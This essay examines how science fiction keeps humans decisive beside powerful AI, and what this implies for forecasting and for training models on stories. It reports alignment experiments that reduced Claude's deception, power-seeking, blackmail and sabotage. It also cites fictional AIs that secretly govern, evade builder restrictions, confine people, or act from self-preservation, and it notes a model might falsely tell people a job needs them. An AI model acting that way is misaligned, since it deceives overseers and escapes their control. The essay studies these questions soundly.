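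It isn't clear why stories worked so much better here than for Geodesic. Anthropic used more capable models and different tests. Its stories also put the AI and its reasoning at the centre, whereas Huck's companion is one of many characters. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations.

The most efficient training data was conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, rather than fiction about an AI hero. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%. The researchers needed about 85 million tokens to do equally well with examples that resembled the tests. The story experiments started from a different rate on a different set of tests, so we can't say exactly how much better the advice worked than the stories.

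### The human decides and the AI assists

In these conversations, as in most of the fiction about helpful machines, a person has a problem and the AI advises them. Kutasov and colleagues print one randomly chosen example, in which the user protects a power grid from cyberattacks. Staff must approve any defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers have started to exploit the delay this causes. The user asks what the threshold should be.

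Claude declines to give a number because it doesn't know enough about this particular grid and thinks such a serious decision belongs to the operations staff, the executives and perhaps the regulators. It still helps a good deal, for example by suggesting that easily reversed defences could run immediately.

The first of these reasons wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that had studied the grid, but the second still would, at least for anyone who thinks people should run their own institutions. A model that learned to defer mainly because it knew too little might stop deferring when it knew more. The experiments didn't test for this, but the possibility is a good argument for keeping the two reasons separate when writing examples.

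The quality of the AI's answers seems to have mattered far more to the success of the advice conversations than putting the human in charge. In preparing the conversations, the researchers had Claude rewrite its answers to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to the 22% they had started from, even though the user still faced the dilemma and the AI still advised.

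Reasons seem to be a large part of that quality. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude on examples in which an AI declined a chance to do something unethical. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI was more likely to reason about its values lowered it to about 3%. To produce the best of these examples, the researchers told the AI to leave final decisions to humans, but also to be honest, open and uncertain, so the effect of deference alone is unknown.

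If reasons matter as much in fiction, a training story shouldn't leave an AI's limits unexplained. Suppose Huck's AI companion says nothing as the raft drifts past Cairo. A human reader can work out that Twain needed the raft to keep going south, but a model could learn that good AIs don't know much about rivers, or that they don't mind whether Jim is free. A safer training story would give the AI a reason, within the story, that the writer would be happy for a real AI to act on.

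A model could take the convention that people decide and the AI assists as a description of what AI can do or as a rule for how it should behave. As a description of superintelligence, it is usually false, as in the plague example. A model that believed the description might hold back, or assure people that a job needed them when it didn't. The risk is probably modest, because developers also train models on many real tasks, which give the models better evidence of what they can do.

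The rule that an AI should leave important decisions to people is close to what AI companies want. Anthropic's training examples follow it, and OpenAI lists human agency among the values its models should follow. The rule makes particular sense while people can't reliably check an AI's judgement. But a model that learned it from adventure plots might apply it to the wrong things, such as leaving a doctor to research a vaccine as well as decide how to use it. In a better training story, the AI would deliver the vaccine on the first afternoon, then let the doctor and her patients decide who should get it first and whether to take it.

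Whether any of this affects real models is conjecture. Geodesic and Anthropic mainly measured whether models would deceive people, seek power or commit blackmail and sabotage. Neither tested whether changing how much the human characters mattered made a difference. Silverbook's second collection would be a convenient place to start such a test, because its beings range from main characters to figures mentioned only in passing, but Tice and colleagues used the stories as a single set.

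A direct test would need two new sets of stories with the same AI and the same principles. In one set, a doctor finds a cure while the AI encourages her. In the other, the AI finds the cure and the doctor decides how to use it. Researchers could train a model on each set and ask both models for help with a hard medical problem. They could then check whether the first model is more likely to leave the work to the user, and whether the second is more likely to make the user's decisions for them.

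## What the cases share and what they can tell us about aligned AI

The table lists the main cases and which of four conditions each writer changes: (1) the AI is far more capable than any person, (2) it wants what is good for people, (3) it is present and free to act, and (4) the outcome depends on what a human character does.

| Case | Condition changed | In-story reason | Does the reason hold up? | Picture of AI it leaves |
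|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | 3 | Physics forbids superintelligence where the story ends | Yes, though the climax strains it | Gods who live a long way off |
| *Dune* | 3 | A religious ban on thinking machines | For a while, but hardly for 10,000 years | A temptation |
| *Star Wars* droids, the *Enterprise* computer | 1 | Usually none | No | A servant that never improves |
| Asimov's Machines | 4 | The First Law makes them run the economy and hide it | Yes | A government that nobody notices |
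| Stross's Eschaton | 2 and 3 | Self-preservation | Yes | A landlord with one rule |
| *Her* | 3, at the end | The AIs' wants have changed | Partly, since they could have left something useful behind | A lover who moves on |
| Culture novels set at the border | 3 | Rival powers object, or open help might do harm | For a revolution, but not for a plague | A great power with a conscience |
| Gurgeh's mission in *The Player of Games* | 1 | Azad would respect only a person's victory | Partly, since officials hide how well he did | A manager who needs a performer |
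| *Person of Interest* | 3 | The Machine's builder restricts what it can tell people | Yes | An informant on a leash |
| "With Folded Hands", *WALL-E* | 2 | The machines follow a badly chosen order | Yes | A jailer who means well |
| *Excession*, *The Adventure* | None, but the stakes are private | Nobody can forgive or consent for someone else | Yes, if the AI lets the choice stand | A host who leaves some things to the guests |

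The AIs in these stories include a jailer, a landlord and a lover who moves on, and nobody could combine them into one forecast. All the writers needed people to matter, and each picture of AI is partly a by-product of how the writer kept people important.

### Weak machines and considerate ones

A reader who wants to learn about aligned AI from these stories can ask whether a kind and fully capable AI would choose the arrangement in the story. In most of the rows it wouldn't, or never gets the chance. Vinge's Powers can't function in the Slow Zone, and R2-D2 can't find the Death Star's weak point himself. Devices like these limit the AI, so the stories show how people get on with a weaker machine, or with none.

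A few of these plot devices could express an AI's goodwill. Asimov's Machines retire when they decide that people have come to rely on them too much, and the *Sleeper Service* leaves Dajeil's memories alone because it wants a real reconciliation. An AI that valued people's freedom might do either without being any less powerful, so these stories can be about aligned AI in a way that *Star Wars* can't.

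An AI's departure can belong to either group, since Asimov's Machines leave for humanity's sake and Samantha in *Her* leaves for her own. In *Person of Interest*, Finch places limits on the Machine that a well-meaning AI might accept from its builder, although the Machine set up a company to get round one of them.

A benevolent AI would stay out of Anna's marriage, but it would try to stop the plague, and adventure writers need dangers like the plague to continue. We therefore tend to learn the most about aligned AI from the stories with the least danger. Famous helpers such as R2-D2 belong in the other rows of the table.

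### Stories that would exist either way

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that people will still decide the important outcomes if AI turns out well. She then notices that a human saves the day in nearly every story she knows. How much should this change her estimate?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of stories would show decisive people if good AI futures really do keep people decisive, and that 90% still would if they don't, because writers need plots. With 1,000 stories from each kind of world, 950 from the first and 900 from the second would show decisive people. Of those 1,850 stories, 51.4% come from the world where people stay decisive. A reader who was 50% confident that good AI futures keep people decisive should therefore become about 51% confident after reading one such story.

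The same selection effect that makes the Culture look like a society of spies applies to the whole genre. Stories in which people matter would reach her whatever the future held, so reading them gives her almost no evidence about that future. Even the gap of five percentage points is generous, since it assumes that writers have some idea of how things will turn out.

Even if she has read 100 such stories, the later ones add very little evidence to the first, because science fiction writers read one another and the same popular science, and they sell to the same editors. If each writer had formed an independent view of the future, each story would multiply the odds by 19/18, and 100 stories would bring them to about 223 to 1, a probability of more than 99%.

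A story that goes against the pressure is more informative. On the same invented numbers, people don't decide the outcome in 50 stories from the first world and 100 from the second. Reading one of those should lower her belief from 50% to 33%, a much larger change. "The Evitable Conflict" is one such story. Asimov had less reason to put the Machines in charge for the sake of the plot, so their rule more probably reflects what he thought in 1950, though he may have been wrong.

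### What an author chose

A story is at best evidence of what its author believes. In a 2003 talk, Yudkowsky named the mistake of treating a story as more than that, and he explained it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements someone invented and selected to write fiction.

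Yudkowsky admits to a lapse of his own. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody pointed out that Vinge didn't seem to think so, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that Tunç doesn't exist. Vinge chose to portray him as crippled, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with his best guess about brain implants. Yudkowsky had relied on an explanation from within the story, when only Vinge's reasons for writing it that way were relevant, and even those were weak evidence.

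A novelist also can't express uncertainty the way a forecaster can. Yudkowsky parodies the attempt with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A story has to settle on one weapon and on thousands of other details. If a plot contains ten independent details and each has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky treats *The Matrix* as equivalent to 100 such details, which makes the chance about 1 in 10^30. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all the work of deciding which futures deserve attention.

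Few people believe that films are prophecies. Yudkowsky notes that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of their nuclear war. He thinks people treat the events as history from somewhere else, asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if it had happened on Alpha Centauri. Similarly, when somebody describes an AI that looks after everyone, somebody else answers, "But look what happened to the people in *WALL-E*," as if those people were real.

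He also quotes Bostrom's observation that we never see a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That may be more probable than a war that human heroes win, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. We also don't see films in which an AI cures a plague within hours of the outbreak.

### Errors in both directions

The pressure to keep people relevant probably distorts readers' expectations of AI in at least five ways, some of which make AI look better and others worse.

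Stories exaggerate how much control people will have. AUTO has an off switch within the captain's reach, and two people undo everything Prime Intellect has done. This error is comforting because it suggests that somebody brave could stop a powerful AI that went wrong.

The stories also exaggerate how much an AI will need people. A reader who took the Referers and Gurgeh as a guide might assume that useful work will always turn up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how AI could improve the world, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects people to stay economically useful for a while, even after AI can do everything better, because it will still be expensive or inefficient at some tasks. But he thinks AI will eventually be so capable and cheap that people will lose this advantage, and that nobody has yet done a good job of imagining the economy that would follow.

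Writers show too few copies of an AI. A character is easier to love or fear if there is only one of it, so the rebels have one R2-D2 and Finch has one Machine. Amodei describes advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies many copies. Showing only one makes AI look less capable of both good and harm than it would be. Ten thousand copies could work on ten thousand diseases at once, but they could also all share a badly chosen goal.

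The remaining two errors make a good future look worse. Fiction contains very little ordinary contented life, because it bores readers, and people may conclude that nobody could be contented in such a world. Amodei argues from real life instead, where most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without minding that somebody else is far better at it. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives meaningless without hunting. He has an obvious interest in a cheerful answer, but readers can check his examples against their own lives, which they can't do with Gurgeh's story.

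Finally, in these stories, being cared for makes people decline. A kind machine can be a menace only if its care ruins people, so the *Axiom*'s passengers can barely stand. A reader could come to distrust any help a machine offers, even a vaccine.

These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different questions. The same books could leave a reader too confident that people could switch off a bad AI and too gloomy about living with a good one. Failure would then seem less dangerous than it is, and success less attractive.

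### Executives who cite Banks

Some of the people building AI cite these stories, though they take very different things from them. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), collects the evidence. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when discussing Amazon's attempt to adapt the Culture novels for television, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Neither example is an argument about AI, and people may enjoy a novel without wanting to live in the society it depicts.

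Elon Musk went further in a June 2018 post, calling himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He has also named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships. In Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025), Tobias Carroll calls him a "bad fan", meaning someone who loves a work but misses its point. The complaint is understandable given Banks's politics. Banks told Conyers that libertarianism seemed to promise everything would be fine if everybody were a bit more selfish, and called it about as right-wing as a person could get. Still, Musk was describing his politics in that post and made no prediction.

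Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes closer to making a prediction. Boucher and McAvan quote him as calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI matches people at general intelligence. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he said that in ten years people will look back and realise they are now "standing in the foothills of the singularity". If Vinge was right that nobody can see past the singularity, nobody can know which picture of life after it is the most accurate, and the series can be the best only in the sense of being the most pleasant.

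The evidence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is thinner. Boucher and McAvan's abstract includes him among those who have declared a preference for Banks, but the article says only that commentators associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture. He does have a link to *Her*. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, he posted the single word "her". He was presumably thinking of Samantha's voice, not the film's ending, in which she leaves her users.

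Amodei makes the clearest inference, writing that Gurgeh's defeat of the emperor shows that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, even in a game that a ruthless society designed. But Gurgeh won because Banks decided that he would. Even within the story, his win isn't good evidence for the claim, since the Culture's machines coached him and managed his mood.

Amodei then gives reasons that don't depend on Gurgeh. He argues that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy appeal to nearly everyone, and that small decisions based on them add up. For example, it is easy to agree that children shouldn't die of a preventable disease, then that this applies to everybody's children, and then that people should work together to prevent it. He thinks such steps tend to lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could speed them up. Boucher and McAvan misreport him as thinking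 that the Culture's values win because it uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence. His argument is a claim about history, which historians can test against evidence, and its strength doesn't depend on Banks's fiction.

Boucher and McAvan's larger argument is that the Culture gives technology executives a ready-made justification for the upheaval they expect AI to cause, including heavy job losses, before it brings abundance. They argue that Special Circumstances, which does shameful things for good ends, makes the upheaval easier to accept for the sake of the abundance. This is possible, but none of the executives' statements that they quote mentions Special Circumstances. They also conclude from the name of Musk's private company, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect manipulating everyone else towards a goal only he can see, but a company name is weak evidence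 for that. Their claim that current models are nowhere near "autonomous intellectual performance" has also dated quickly, since models can now finish week-long tasks.

Critics mostly accuse the executives of misreading. *La ciencia ficción que leyeron (y malinterpretaron) los tecnoligarcas* (Díez, 2026) makes the charge in its title. In *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Kane interviews the historian Jill Lepore and asks what technology leaders miss in their favourite stories. Stross, whom Boucher and McAvan quote, says that billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. These critics may all be right about the books, but understanding every irony in Banks would not teach an executive more about AI, because a novel's warnings are no better as evidence than its promises.

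Some critics reject one novelist's vision of the future but rely on another's. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) rejects the idea of an effortless AI utopia, then says he will "go with sci-fi as our guide" and recommends a more realistic writer. He reasons that economic history may not help much because no earlier invention had the potential to replace people altogether. But novels can't serve as precedents, even if history offers few.

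### What a made-up case can prove

In a footnote, Amodei admits to breaking his own rule against bringing in science fiction, and defends the genre as one of our only sources of "expansive thought experiments about the future". The defence is good if we take that phrase literally. Philosophers' thought experiments never happened either, but they can refute a claim about every possible case, because one possible counterexample is enough. Underhill's hammer in "With Folded Hands" is a counterexample to the claim that a machine which keeps people safe must be good for them. But we can't learn from the story how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

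Fiction is therefore a reasonable guide to what a rule would imply and what we would want, but a poor guide to what will happen. Writers test rules on particular cases, even when they don't mean to. Picard's officers can discuss the Prime Directive calmly until they hear the child Sarjenka, and then they find they believe in it less firmly than they thought. The writer can rig such a test by making the child charming, so a careful reader would change the details and ask whether a rude child on the same planet should also live.

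Writing a story also forces an author to be explicit about values that an essay can leave vague. Most people would agree that an AI should respect our choices and also protect us. In *The Adventure*, Armstrong had to decide what happens when Grant demands full control of his own mind and is certain to misuse it. Grant's granddaughter hands over the laptop and later resets him. Readers who think she should have refused, or left him in his fortress, learn how they themselves rank freedom against safety.

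Stories are also good at finding objections to a proposed good life. Banks plainly liked the Culture, but he gave its critics strong lines. "You're ruled by your machines," Horza tells one of its agents in *Consider Phlebas*. In *Look to Windward*, Ziller says that the Culture's people got rid of every real danger, found their lives hollow, and began to create imitations of the terrors their ancestors had struggled to escape. He might be right, and we can look for evidence outside the book, for example by asking whether people in safe countries who go rock climbing do it because their lives feel empty.

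*Learning from counterfactuals* credits Wei Dai with the term "fictional insight" for when a story shows readers an idea they hadn't considered. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from novels because it would already have thought of everything, but the rest of us often overlook possibilities. The essay adds that readers' reactions to disasters that never happened can still inform their decisions.

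Banks told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". He called it an attempt to lay down a marker for how a society with enormous power might order itself, and thought humans might have to alter their genes, as well as create strong AI, before they could aspire to anything like it. He also said he had successfully resisted the urge to explain how the Culture came to combine so much power with so much decency, which is the explanation an AI company would most need. Readers can learn from Banks what living with kind Minds might be like, and perhaps whether they would want to, but he offers no help with making Minds kind.

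### Would the plot survive without it?

A reader can test any feature of a fictional AI by asking whether the plot would survive without it. If it wouldn't, the writer would have included the feature whether or not he believed in it, so it deserves almost no weight as evidence of his views. If the plot would carry on much as before, the writer had more freedom, and the feature is more likely to show what he thought.

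The *Enterprise* computer's lack of ambition fails this test, because a computer that offered Picard a plan in every crisis would end most episodes early. Samantha's departure also fails, because *Her* would have no ending without it. The humanoids' inability to see why Underhill wants his hammer fails too.

The Minds' control of the Culture does better on this test. Most of *The Player of Games* takes place in Azad, and a secret service run by humans could have blackmailed Gurgeh just as well. Banks put machines in charge anyway, and his interviews confirm that he expected them to be. The terminals his characters carry also pass, since few of his plots depend on them. He invented them decades ago and later told Conyers that he had more or less got them right, because they resemble smartphones. That is only one success, and we know about it because it came true, so it doesn't prove that the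 test works.

A feature can also fail the test and still be accurate. Forster needed Vashti to talk to her son through a glowing plate because his story is about people who hardly ever meet face to face, and video calls arrived all the same. Failing the test means only that the story gives us no reason to expect the feature, so any reason has to come from elsewhere. Gurgeh's boredom, for example, serves the plot. If he had been happy at home, he would have been much harder to tempt into cheating and might never have gone to Azad. Asking pensioners would be a better way to learn whether people would be bored in a world that no longer needed their work.
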